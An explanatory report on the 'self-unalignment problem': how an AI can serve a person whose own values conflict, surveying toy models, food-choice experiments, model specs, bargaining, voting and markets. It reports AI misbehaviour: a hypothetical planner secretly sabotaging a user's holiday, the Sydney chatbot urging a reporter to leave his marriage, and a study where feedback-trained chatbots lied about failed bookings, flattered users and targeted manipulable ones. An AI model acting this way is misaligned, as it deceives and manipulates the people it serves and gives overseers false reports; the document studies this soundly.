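# The self-unalignment problem: aligning AI with people whose own values conflict

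## What does it mean to say that a person is not aligned with themselves?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as the people they serve want them to. Much of this research starts from a simple picture in which one AI finds out what one person wants and does it. The self-unalignment problem is that people often want things that conflict, and then "do what the human wants" may not determine a single course of action.

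The name comes from Kulveit and Hadshar's *The self-unalignment problem*, posted on 14 April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Jan Kulveit founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague. According to a note at the end of the post, the framing and ideas are mostly his, and Rose Hadshar did most of the writing.

### Alignment as a relation

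The post treats alignment as a relation between two systems, an AI (A) and whoever it serves (H). H is a person here, but can also be a group or a company. Alignment proposals differ on what the relation is. In some, A must keep learning H's preferences in cooperation with H. In others, A infers the goals that would explain H's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Because alignment is a relation between A and H, the nature of H affects what alignment means in practice.

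Kulveit and Hadshar then put H on both sides of the alignment relation. In logic, a relation is reflexive if everything has that relation to itself. "Is as tall as" is reflexive, since everyone is as tall as themselves, but "is taller than" is not. We can test any account of alignment in the same way, by asking whether H would count as aligned with H if H were their own assistant. For example, if an aligned assistant is defined as one that acts on its user's considered goals, then a user who regularly spends evenings in ways they regret would fail as their own assistant and is self-unaligned under that definition.

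Kulveit and Hadshar claim in the post that, for most existing accounts of alignment, either H clearly fails this test or it is unclear whether H passes. They don't go through the proposals one at a time, so the claim rests largely on how plausible their model of H is. They object that other researchers treat people's incoherence as a detail to add after solving alignment for an H with no particular contents, but they don't accuse those researchers of believing that people are coherent. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Kulveit says that the difficulty arises even with one AI and one human, because "the human is not an internally aligned agent".

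One reader commented that the post's title seemed to describe a need to unalign oneself, and proposed "the self-alignment problem" instead. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, replied that this would suggest a project of aligning yourself with yourself. That may be worth doing, but the post asks what an AI should do for a person whose values still conflict.

### The toy model

In Kulveit and Hadshar's simple model, H has a set of parts, p₁ to pₙ, with different goals, motivations or preferences. It is sometimes useful to describe a part as an agent in its own right. The parts share a world model, so they agree about what causes what and differ only in what they want. An aggregation mechanism, Σ, turns what the parts want into an action, given the world model.

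On the podcast, Kulveit uses himself as an example. He wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, drink good tea and spend time with his partner. People can combine such desires in very different ways. *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) describes people with something like an "internal dictatorship", who suppress many of their own motivations. Kulveit says he strives for an arrangement in which his different desires cooperate and "trust the whole". In the toy model, these two arrangements are different versions of Σ.

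Once H has this structure, "what H wants" can mean at least three things: what the person ends up doing or saying (the output of Σ), what the individual parts want, or the output of a Pareto-optimal procedure for combining them. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available change would make one part better off without making another worse off.

An example invented for this report shows how much these readings can differ. A person with two parts, Work and Rest, has a free evening. The numbers show how much each part values each possible evening.

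| Evening | Value to Work | Value to Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the report | 10 | 0 |
| Sleep | 0 | 10 |
| One hour's work, then sleep | 7 | 7 |
| Scroll on the phone | 1 | 2 |

In this person, Σ lets each part propose its favourite evening and block the other's proposal. If both parts block, the person drifts into scrolling. Work proposes the report, but Rest blocks it because Rest would get 0 from the report and 2 from scrolling. Rest proposes sleep, but Work blocks it because Work would get 0 from sleep and 1 from scrolling. Since both proposals are blocked, the person scrolls.

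On the first reading, this person wants to scroll. The second reading gives two answers, the report and sleep, and no evening satisfies both. The third reading rules out scrolling, because an hour's work followed by sleep is better for both parts, but it leaves the other three evenings open. If the person chose any one of those three, switching to any other evening would be worse for Work or for Rest.

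Choosing among the three requires a further rule. One could give Work a weight w between 0 and 1, give Rest the remaining 1 − w, and pick the evening with the highest weighted total. The compromise scores 7 whatever the weight, the report scores 10w, and sleep scores 10(1 − w). The compromise therefore wins when w is between 0.3 and 0.7, the report wins above that range, and sleep wins below it, but Pareto-optimality does not determine what w should be.

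The example also shows that reflexivity fails under some definitions of alignment. If alignment means following the output of Σ, the person is self-aligned by definition, because whatever they do is the output of Σ. But this definition counts anything Σ produces as aligned, including an evening that both parts rank below the compromise. If alignment means reaching a Pareto-optimal outcome, the person who scrolls is not aligned with themselves. If it means giving each part what it most wants, nobody with these two parts could be self-aligned.

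Σ can produce such a poor result partly because Work and Rest are computationally bounded, meaning that they can do only a limited amount of thinking. As described, each considers only its own favourites. With a little more thought, Work could foresee Rest's block and propose the compromise, which Rest would have good reason to accept. But if only Work could think more, it might use the extra thinking to find ways around the block. On AXRP, Kulveit treats it as an open question whether a balance between bounded agents survives when they become more or less bounded. He suggests studying this with board games, by replacing the players in a given position with stronger ones and seeing whether each side's chance of winning changes.

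### The 2018 model of the mind

Kulveit had set out the core of the argument more than four years earlier, under the heading "No clear self-alignment", in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). That post starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error in its predictions. Active inference extends the theory to action by proposing that an organism can also reduce the error by changing the world to match its predictions.

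Kulveit guesses that motivation comes from subsystems that each track a variable, such as hunger or social status, and "predict" that it is in a desirable state. When the prediction is wrong, the error creates pressure to act. Many of these subsystems run at once on limited resources and interfere with one another.

On this view, a person's decision results from an interaction between subsystems, and there may be no utility function that describes it. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent always chooses the available outcome with the highest number. Kulveit's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If we treat the joint results of the rounds as the choices of a single agent, he writes, that agent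 is generally not maximising anything.

The free evening is a shorter example. When the options are the report, a full night's sleep, the compromise and scrolling, the person scrolls. When only the compromise and scrolling are available, both parts of the person propose the compromise, neither blocks it, and the person does an hour's work and goes to bed. No single utility function over evenings can explain both choices, because it would have to rank scrolling above the compromise for the first and below it for the second.

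Kulveit expects people to behave almost like utility maximisers when one subsystem is in control, as in decisions within a narrow domain, or when the subsystems bargain or trade, at least for a time. He expects the largest departures when subsystems are stuck in a non-cooperative Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own move. The scrolling evening is an example, because if either part lifted its block while the other kept theirs, the part that lifted it would get 0. As informal support, Kulveit points out that people are fairly consistent when they trade stocks for money, but many will exchange money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations.

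He doesn't claim to have originated the idea that a mind has many parts, and says there are dozens of versions of it. He thinks psychologists tend to make the parts too complex, describing subpersonalities that are almost complete people and so explaining a human as a collection of humans. The agents in Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* often seem to him too simple. In the comments, he says his combination of subagents with predictive processing may be new.

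Kulveit presents the model as a best guess. He says that he is very uncertain about how minds work and has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience, and he trusts the research questions he draws from the model more than its details. When a commenter pressed him, he put his confidence at 0.95 for predictive processing as an account of perception, 0.6 for active inference as a basic design principle of the mind, and 0.8 for the hypothesis that combines these with a mind made up of many agents. The same commenter objected that the point about many agents did not need predictive processing. The objection seems right, but it doesn't weaken the later argument, because the 2023 toy model assumes no particular theory of the brain.

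### Evidence from reversed choices

If people have parts that want different things, their choices might change depending on which part is stronger at the time. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested for such changes with 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack to receive at a set time one week later, either fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. A week later, they let everyone choose again, this time to eat the snack immediately. They divided the participants into four groups of 50 according to whether each choice fell just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry.

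The group that chose after lunch both times is the most informative, because a change in appetite cannot easily explain their choices. Of these 50 people, 37 (74%) chose fruit for the following week, but 62% of those 37 switched to an unhealthy snack when the day came. Only one of the 13 who had first chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Among people who were hungry both times, 11 chose fruit in advance, and 82% of those switched to an unhealthy snack.

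It is tempting to see two parts here, one that plans and one that eats. The experiment does not establish that, and Read and van Leeuwen themselves explain the reversal with a single formula. In their account a person values an option by adding the benefit available now to all later benefits multiplied by a factor β, which is below 1. (The full formula also has an ordinary discount rate, which their worked example sets aside.) Let fruit bring a benefit of 25 at once and 200 later, let chocolate bring 100 at once and 100 later, and let β be 0.5. For a choice today:

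- fruit is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125
- chocolate is worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

For a choice that takes effect later, β applies to everything:

- fruit is worth 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5
- chocolate is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100.

The preference reverses even though the same rule, with the same numbers, produced both choices. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that some formal models describe a person as interacting short-term and long-term selves, while others keep a single preference relation and widen what it covers, for instance to include commitments. We cannot choose between these two kinds of model from snack choices alone.

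The reversal is still a problem for defining alignment by the output of Σ, whether or not the person is modeled as having parts. The same person gives one output on Monday for the following Monday and a different one when that day arrives, so the definition must specify when the output is taken as well as whose it is.

How common such reversals are depends on whether one counts each dish or the whole meal as a choice. In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, Danzer and Zeidler (2024) had 73 people at a college canteen in Bavaria choose lunches for the same day and for a week ahead. When choosing for the same day, people shifted towards unhealthier main courses and healthier desserts. These shifts roughly cancelled out, and the healthiness of whole meals did not differ significantly between the advance and immediate choices.

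When people change their minds about groceries, the changes don't always cancel out. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) ran a home delivery programme for 389 shoppers in Chicago and Los Angeles, who ordered a week ahead and could exchange up to four items at the door. When nothing bound them to their orders, 46% exchanged at least one item, and the baskets they kept had less fruit and vegetables and more calories than the ones they had ordered. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that these changes were random variation around stable preferences.

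Economists usually treat the advance order as what the person really wants and the exchange as a mistake. Sadoff and colleagues call this "simply tradition" and calculate the result both ways. The median person who changed their basket lost about 5% of its value when judged by the preferences in the advance orders, but the freedom to change it was worth about as much when judged by the preferences at the door.

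## What happens when an AI is aligned with such a person anyway?

Assistants have to handle people's conflicting wishes even though their developers haven't first settled what it means to serve someone with such wishes. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar offer what they call a rough classification of how existing proposals do this. Some align the AI with the output of Σ, some with the parts, and some have it learn a model of the whole person but leave open what it does next.

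### Serving the output of Σ

An AI aligned with the output of Σ learns what the person says, chooses or approves of, and tries to bring about more of it. People combine their preferences in ways that represent them imperfectly, so an AI that looks only at the result will keep neglecting some of the parts. For example, the person with the free evening scrolls because Work and Rest block each other's plans, and such an AI would find better things to scroll through.

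Kulveit and Hadshar also doubt that this kind of alignment is stable. A capable learner will work out which parts of the person produce the output, and may then raise approval by changing those parts. In their example, a user asks an assistant for help being more productive at work. The user also cares about friends, family, sports and art, and would probably give work more attention, at least for a while, if they stopped caring about those things. The AI may understand that the user doesn't "really want" this, but it obeys the request because that is what it is aligned with.

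The free evening shows why an AI of this kind might not notice a problem. Suppose the person asks for help finishing the report. The assistant could suggest an hour's work and then sleep, or it could wear down the person's wish for rest until it no longer gets in the way of the report. In the second case, the person finishes the report, as requested, and is no longer frustrated by the lack of rest. Asking beforehand would reveal the difference, since few people who want to get more done would agree to stop caring about their family. The example therefore applies most strongly to an AI that maximises the approval it will receive after it has had a chance to change the person.

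### Serving the parts

An AI aligned with the parts learns what each part wants and looks for a better outcome than Σ would produce. It might replace Σ with a procedure that involves more thinking, as when a committee replaces simple majority voting with a bargaining scheme. It might make every available Pareto improvement. Where H is a group, several AIs might each learn one member's preferences and then negotiate. The danger is that the result contradicts what the person has decided using their own Σ.

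Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a user who wants help choosing a nice destination for a holiday with their partner. The AI simulates years of the user's inner dialogue. It concludes that the user secretly wants to break up, stays only because they fear living alone, and could overcome that fear by staying at a friend's place. So it books a horrible destination to provoke a fight that will end the relationship.

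The AI's prediction might be right, but the user hasn't made that decision and would presumably cancel the booking on learning what it was for. The example is also no objection to an AI that makes only Pareto improvements, which leave every part of the user at least as well off. Such an AI could not book the hotel, because the part of the user that is attached to the partner would lose by the break-up. The AI in the example dismisses that loss only by judging the attachment unhealthy. An AI limited to Pareto improvements could still suggest the compromise to the person who scrolls.

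### Learning the whole person

A developer can also train a model with enough capacity to represent everything at once, including the parts' preferences, Σ and the person's picture of the world. Kulveit and Hadshar think something similar happens in large language models, and that developers who ignore the problem get this result by default. They think it is often unclear what the AI should then optimise. They assume the next step is usually to loosen the computational limits on every component, so that the AI acts on something like a faster-thinking version of the person.

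Such an AI's behavior may depend on details that nobody chose. It may represent some parts more faithfully because they are easier to represent, and extra computation may help some parts more than others. In the free evening example, suppose that more computation finds a way of doing the report that is worth 30 to Work instead of 10, but finds nothing new for Rest. Before, the compromise had the highest weighted total whenever Work's weight was between 0.3 and 0.7. Now the report has the highest total at every weight above 0.25, sleep has it at every weight below that, and the compromise never does, even though the person values the old options exactly as before. A designer could undo this by rescaling Work's numbers, but would then be deciding how much each part ought to gain from better thinking. Kulveit and Hadshar say it is unclear whether the parts should grow in proportion.

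They know of no proposal that handles these conflicts satisfactorily and is specific enough to serve as a training objective. They also don't think developers can leave the matter to more powerful AIs later, because current systems already have to act on conflicting wishes.

### "Do what I said"

One commenter on the post proposed giving up on learning values and going back to "do what I said" plus "do not damage". The commenter argued that damage is easier to specify than a good life, because death, bodily harm and the destruction of civilisation are relatively simple to describe, and people could base the definitions on existing laws and experiments. Another commenter doubted that these terms would stay simple. People already disagree about whether some surgeries harm or improve the body, and uploading a mind to a computer might or might not count as death.

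Kulveit replied that "do what I said" is roughly alignment with the output of Σ again. For most non-trivial requests, an AI needs a fairly complex model of what the words mean, and a strong learner will still find out what led the person to say them. Instructions also conflict, as when developers tell a model to be both "helpful" and "harmless". Almost any action carries some risk of damage, so a strict reading of "do not do damage" can require doing nothing.

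The commenter answered that a consumer's home robot would probably have learned from a very large dataset which outcomes are good or bad in almost every situation. That is plausible for cleaning a kitchen. But the commenter also described having a rule against drinking alcohol and wanting a drink. If the owner tells the robot on Monday never to bring alcohol and on Friday to bring some, the robot can't work out which instruction to obey just from knowing that alcohol is harmful.

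### The Sydney conversation

Kulveit and Hadshar use a real case to show that the same behaviour can be interpreted in many ways. In February 2023, a New York Times reporter talked with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot described fantasies of hacking and spreading misinformation, said it loved the reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. The usual interpretation is that the model was plainly misaligned.

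The reporter presumably wanted to stay with his wife. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that he also wanted a shocking and memorable story, and that a clever enough reader could have inferred this from his prompts. If he wanted both, the chatbot did well, since he stayed married and published a great story.

Microsoft's instructions to its chatbot can be simplified to three: avoid anything illegal, racist or offensive; be helpful to the user; and be engaging. A declaration of love is engaging and arguably not offensive. Helpfulness is harder to interpret. It could mean serving the user even against Microsoft's wishes, but Microsoft more likely wanted the chatbot to respond to each prompt as Microsoft would want. The company's own wishes were probably divided too: part of it wanted attention, part worried about bad publicity, and part cared about shareholders and might have preferred that the chatbot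 seem too capable rather than not capable enough.

Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that all of Sydney's behaviour counts as aligned under some implicit definition, so developers with no explicit idea of how their AI deals with conflicting wishes may get "pretty much anything". They don't conclude that Sydney was "actually quite smart and aligned", but one commenter called it "exactly aligned", because the reporter had brought up Carl Jung's idea of a hidden, repressed side of the personality and asked the chatbot to play along.

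The reporter is a weak example of inner conflict because he wanted a story and wanted to stay married, which are compatible, and he got both. Microsoft fits the toy model better, where its departments correspond to the parts of a mind.

The case may reveal a gap in the concept of alignment, or it may only show that some readings of the concept are bad. Almost any standard has silly readings. A restaurant that burns a critic's dinner helps the critic write a lively review, but nobody would conclude that good service is ill-defined. The holiday planner and the productivity assistant also strike most readers as failures, so readers must already have some way to rule out such behaviour. They may be relying on a rule that an AI must not serve people by means those people would reject if they knew about them.

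That rule excludes both assistants, but it doesn't settle what an AI should do about the free evening. The AI could openly propose the report, sleep or the compromise, and each could reasonably be what the person wants. The gap is therefore real but narrower than "pretty much anything" suggests, because it is limited to cases where a person is divided between defensible options. The practical warning is stronger than the conceptual one, because training will favour some interpretation of what the person wants whether or not a developer has chosen it, and that interpretation may be one of the bad ones.

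### What a chatbot learns from approval

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. A rating is an output of Σ at one moment, so training on ratings is the closest existing practice to aligning an AI with that output. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a chatbot can win approval by harmful means. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot towards responses that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down.

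Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to encourage users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and liked to hear support for it. In a further experiment, the researchers made only 2% of these users easy to win over with encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

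Attempts to prevent this worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. When a second model filtered out problematic conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking.

Much of this has little to do with inner conflict. The user with the failed booking has one clear wish and lacks information, and the political agreement is flattery. The closest match is the setting where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge undecided users towards trying it. This is the instability that Kulveit and Hadshar predicted, in which an AI gains approval by changing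 what the person decides. However, the researchers who built the simulation designed it to reward this nudging, and they call that set-up unrealistic.

The experiment is two years old, and its largest model, with 27 billion parameters, is far weaker than current systems. No real users took part, but evidence from real users came in January 2026.

### How users rate conversations that may work against their values

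Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. When the paper appeared, two of its four authors were at Anthropic and another was in the research group that Kulveit founded. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for each of these. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated this potential in the rest, from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's.

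Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might severely distort a user's beliefs about reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and severe potential for distorted actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

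The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations (roughly 270 of the 1.5 million) that a user had already acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, making remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true number is probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

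The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may be the cause, but allow that people may simply have a robust desire to defer.

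The cases of regret are the best evidence here of inner conflict. These users judged the same act differently at different times, like the office workers who chose fruit for next week and chocolate on the day, although some may have changed their minds only because the message was badly received. The ratings are weaker evidence. Claude also confirmed some users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, and a thumbs-up for that reflects error and flattery. The researchers did not compare users' ratings with their later opinions, so high ratings alone can't show that part of the user objected.

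By "values" Sharma and colleagues mean deeper guiding principles, as opposed to "shallow preferences" that apply only in particular instances. Under their definition, acting on a user's momentary wish counts as disempowerment if it conflicts with the user's lasting principles. Favoring the principles may be right, but it settles in advance a conflict that Kulveit and Hadshar want alignment researchers to address openly.

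### The rules developers now write

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

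OpenAI's new Model Spec addresses the difference between a user's immediate and deeper wishes. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that they might regret it, but it should not act on a guess about the user's eventual choice as though the user had already made it.

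This comes closest to alignment with the output of Σ, with a chance for the user to reflect before the output counts. It rules out almost exactly what the holiday planner does. In March 2026, OpenAI had given a related reason for having models follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result. It said it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society.

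The rule still leaves GPT with influence over the conflict. Reminding the person with the free evening about a deadline strengthens Work, and mentioning how tired they sound strengthens Rest. Waiting for the user to decide doesn't help much when they decide one thing on Monday and the opposite on Friday. Mowshowitz likes much of the Spec but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

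Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An AI that relies on character has to use its own judgement about a divided user. This is the closest of the three approaches to learning the whole person, and it carries the same risk, because the AI's judgement depends on what training happened to instil. Sharma and colleagues argue that such judgement should be limited, because people have to discover their values for themselves, and an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for a user's risks disempowering that user, even if its intentions are good.

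## Can the parts' conflict be settled by bargaining, voting or markets?

The commenter who thought Kulveit's argument in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) did not need predictive processing was also more optimistic about its implications. They wrote that it would be "a win" if we could see the mind as a collection of agents with their own utility functions. They thought aligning an AI with such a collection was "not too hard", provided someone finds a reasonable way to divide utility fairly among the agents. Economists have worked on fair division between people for decades, so a designer could borrow their methods. Kulveit expects the parts to agree easily on some things, such as that it is better not to die a horrible death, so the methods matter where the parts don't easily agree.

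### Bargaining

In bargaining theory, each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

The rule handles the free evening well. The fallback is scrolling, worth 1 to Work and 2 to Rest, so the compromise gives them gains of 6 and 5, for a product of 30. Neither the report nor sleep can be the agreement, because each leaves one part worse off than scrolling. The rule needs no weight w, and multiplying all of Work's numbers by three would not change the result.

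But the rule does need fallbacks, and these depend on how capable each part is. In another invented example, Work and Rest divide ten hours, and each values every hour it gets at 1. Without an agreement, Work gets 1 hour, Rest gets 2, and the person wastes the other seven. If an agreement gives Work x hours, the product of the gains is

(x − 1) × (10 − x − 2).

This is highest at x = 4.5, so Work gets 4.5 hours and Rest gets 5.5. Now suppose an AI gives both parts more computation, but only Work finds a use for it. Work becomes so good at planning around Rest that it could secure 5 hours without an agreement. The product becomes (x − 5) × (8 − x), which is highest at x = 6.5. Rest's share falls from 5.5 hours to 3.5, although neither part's preferences have changed.

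Making the parts grow at the same rate doesn't fix this, because the equilibrium may still move, as Kulveit warned in the 2018 post. In the example, Work's share is 5 hours plus half the difference between its fallback and Rest's. If both fallbacks double, to 2 and 4, Work's share falls from 4.5 hours to 4.

In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar say that giving every part more computation and letting them bargain might work but "could also turn out pretty badly". They also leave open whether the original balance between the parts should be preserved. A designer could freeze the fallbacks at their original levels, but for someone who has neglected their health for years, that would preserve the bargain that caused the neglect. A good enough specification of a negotiation that improves itself might solve these problems, but Kulveit and Hadshar regard writing that specification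 as the hard core of the original problem, restated.

A party to a negotiation may also gain by exaggerating its fallback, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. In the ten-hours example, Work would get 6.5 hours just by convincing the AI that its fallback was 5. People can misstate their own parts' fallbacks without meaning to. Someone who insists that they would only lie awake worrying if they stopped work is understating what Rest could get on its own.

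### Giving more say to the part that predicts better

Critch's paper is better known for a theorem, which Kulveit and Hadshar discuss as a partial solution. It concerns two parties who share one machine and differ in their beliefs as well as their goals. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state it in a form that is easy to apply. A policy is Pareto-optimal for the two parties if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the machine always picks the action α that maximises

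w₁ · P₁(o | do(a)) · E₁(α) + w₂ · P₂(o | do(a)) · E₂(α).

Here E₁(α) is the utility the first party expects from α under its own beliefs. P₁(o | do(a)) is the probability that the first party's original beliefs gave to everything the machine has since observed, given the machine's actions. The second party's terms are defined the same way. The machine therefore evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to whichever party predicted events better.

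Critch and Russell illustrate this with the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

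The theorem produces the bet when Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake turns out to be red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 3. A robot with fixed weights can't make this bet, because it splits the cake whatever the colour if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and always favours the same person if her weight is outside that range.

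Both parties like the bet only because each is confident that the other is wrong. The bet always produces 30 in total, while the split always produces 40. Bob gets nothing if the cake is red, and Critch and Russell note that such a contract needs parties who will still honour it once they know who has won. Alice and Bob can at least sign a contract, but it is hard to say what would count as a part of someone's mind agreeing to such a bet.

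Kulveit and Hadshar call the theorem's result "somewhat cruel" because some parts could lose their influence for having worse models of the world, which has nothing to do with whether their values matter. They add that if each part must divide limited computation between working out its values and predicting events, parts with simple values will have more left for prediction and will tend to win.

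The free evening shows how fast this can happen. Suppose Work thinks there is a 90% chance that a late report will cause trouble at the office, and Rest thinks the chance is 10%. The person hands it in late and there is trouble. If the two parts started with equal weights, Work now has 0.9 and Rest has 0.1. Since this puts Work above 0.7, the point at which the report beats the compromise, an AI following the theorem will choose the report on the next such evening. After three independent episodes like this, the ratio of Work's weight to Rest's is 729 to 1. Rest loses this weight because it was wrong about the office, even though it may have been right about how tired the person was.

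However, this objection doesn't apply to Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model. Its parts share a world model, so they assign the same probability to every observation. Critch and Russell prove that the weights then never change, and the machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities, as the economist John Harsanyi had recommended. The objection applies only when the parts have different beliefs. Kulveit's 2018 model suggests that they do, because its motivations act only through layers of prediction and are hard to separate from beliefs.

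Critch offers a kinder interpretation of the shifting weights. He suggests that if people already combine several outlooks in roughly this way, the shift towards one of them might feel from the inside like "finding an answer" to a moral question. Someone who gives up an old ambition after seeing where it led may not feel that a part of them was treated cruelly. But under the theorem, the weights would shift in the same way after a lucky guess about the colour of a cake.

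### Voting

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, for example by a vote. Many voting rules need only a ranking from each voter, so nobody has to measure how much more Work wants the report than Rest wants sleep. On the free evening, each part could give 3 points to its favourite option, 2 to the next, 1 to the third and none to the last. The compromise would win with 4 points, against 3 each for the report and sleep and 2 for scrolling, so even this simple rule does better than the person's own Σ.

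A vote also requires a list of voters, and the toy model has no rule for counting the parts of a person. Suppose Work is actually two parts, ambition and a fear of letting colleagues down, which rank the evenings identically. The report and the compromise then tie with 6 points each. If Work is three parts, the report wins 9 to 8.

In the 2018 post, Kulveit observes that an AI can also influence which of a person's subsystems get heard by how it words its questions, and that the results could then be "quite arbitrary". "Do you want to finish what you started?" and "How are you feeling?" are both fair questions, but they are likely to bring out different parts.

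Kulveit and Hadshar consider social choice theory clearly relevant but doubt that it contains a full solution. In the research they know of, the voters usually share the same beliefs about the world, and the theory has little to offer about voters who can do only a limited amount of thinking or whose preferences develop over time. They suggest that the neighbouring field of information design could help with differences in belief.

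On AXRP, Kulveit adds that social choice theory works in only one direction, from the members' preferences to a decision. The decision is usually something like a contract, which has no wishes of its own, so the theory has no easy way to express a company's wish that its employees were more loyal. The theory has the same gap when applied to one person, because people have wishes about their own parts. Someone may want to become less ambitious, which is a wish of the whole person about one of the parts that votes.

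### Markets

Kulveit thinks markets are the best existing model of influence in both directions, since traders move prices and prices change what traders do. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, described a market model of a mind that comes from work with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. In this model, many tiny agents bid in an auction to control the next action. Each agent's bid includes what it wants to do and how much reward it expects to earn, and the winner receives the reward the action actually brings.

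The first problem with a market between the parts is its currency. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that when the traders are computations representing different values, the natural currency is the amount of computation each has used. Suppose a part called Work can judge a plan by counting finished pages, which takes 1 unit, while a part called Friendship has to imagine how a conversation would go, which takes 20. With 100 units each, Work can compare a hundred plans and Friendship only five. Friendship can accept a smaller share of the person's life, or it can switch to a measure that takes less computation, such as the number of messages sent. Kulveit and Hadshar expect pressure towards both.

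Filan pointed out that the auction model includes a kind of welfare system, in which every agent regularly receives some money and can bid again however often it has failed. That would keep Friendship in the market, but Friendship would still pay twenty times as much as Work to evaluate a plan.

Traders can also collude, and a market cannot stop them by itself, which is why working markets usually have rules and regulators. Kulveit notes that the dynamics change once participants can make deals outside the market. He also wants a theory that covers self-sabotage, and he doubts that bids and prices are rich enough to describe it. He still thinks markets are likely to be part of the solution.

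### Preferences about preferences

People often have views about which of their own wishes should win. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Such meta-preferences seem to offer a way to settle the conflict, because the AI could back whichever part the person endorses.

Kulveit and Hadshar reply that naive versions of this only move the conflict up a level. A person's preferences and meta-preferences influence each other until they reach a fixed point, a combination that further reflection doesn't change. Kulveit and Hadshar think people have many such fixed points, possibly infinitely many.

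For example, suppose people who lean towards Work admire ambition, and people who lean towards Rest admire calm. In each round of reflection, the person raises Work's weight by 0.1 if it is above 0.5 and lowers it by 0.1 if it is below, stopping at 1 or 0. Someone who starts at 0.6 ends up living entirely for work, someone who starts at 0.4 ends up with no ambition, and both would approve of how they turned out.

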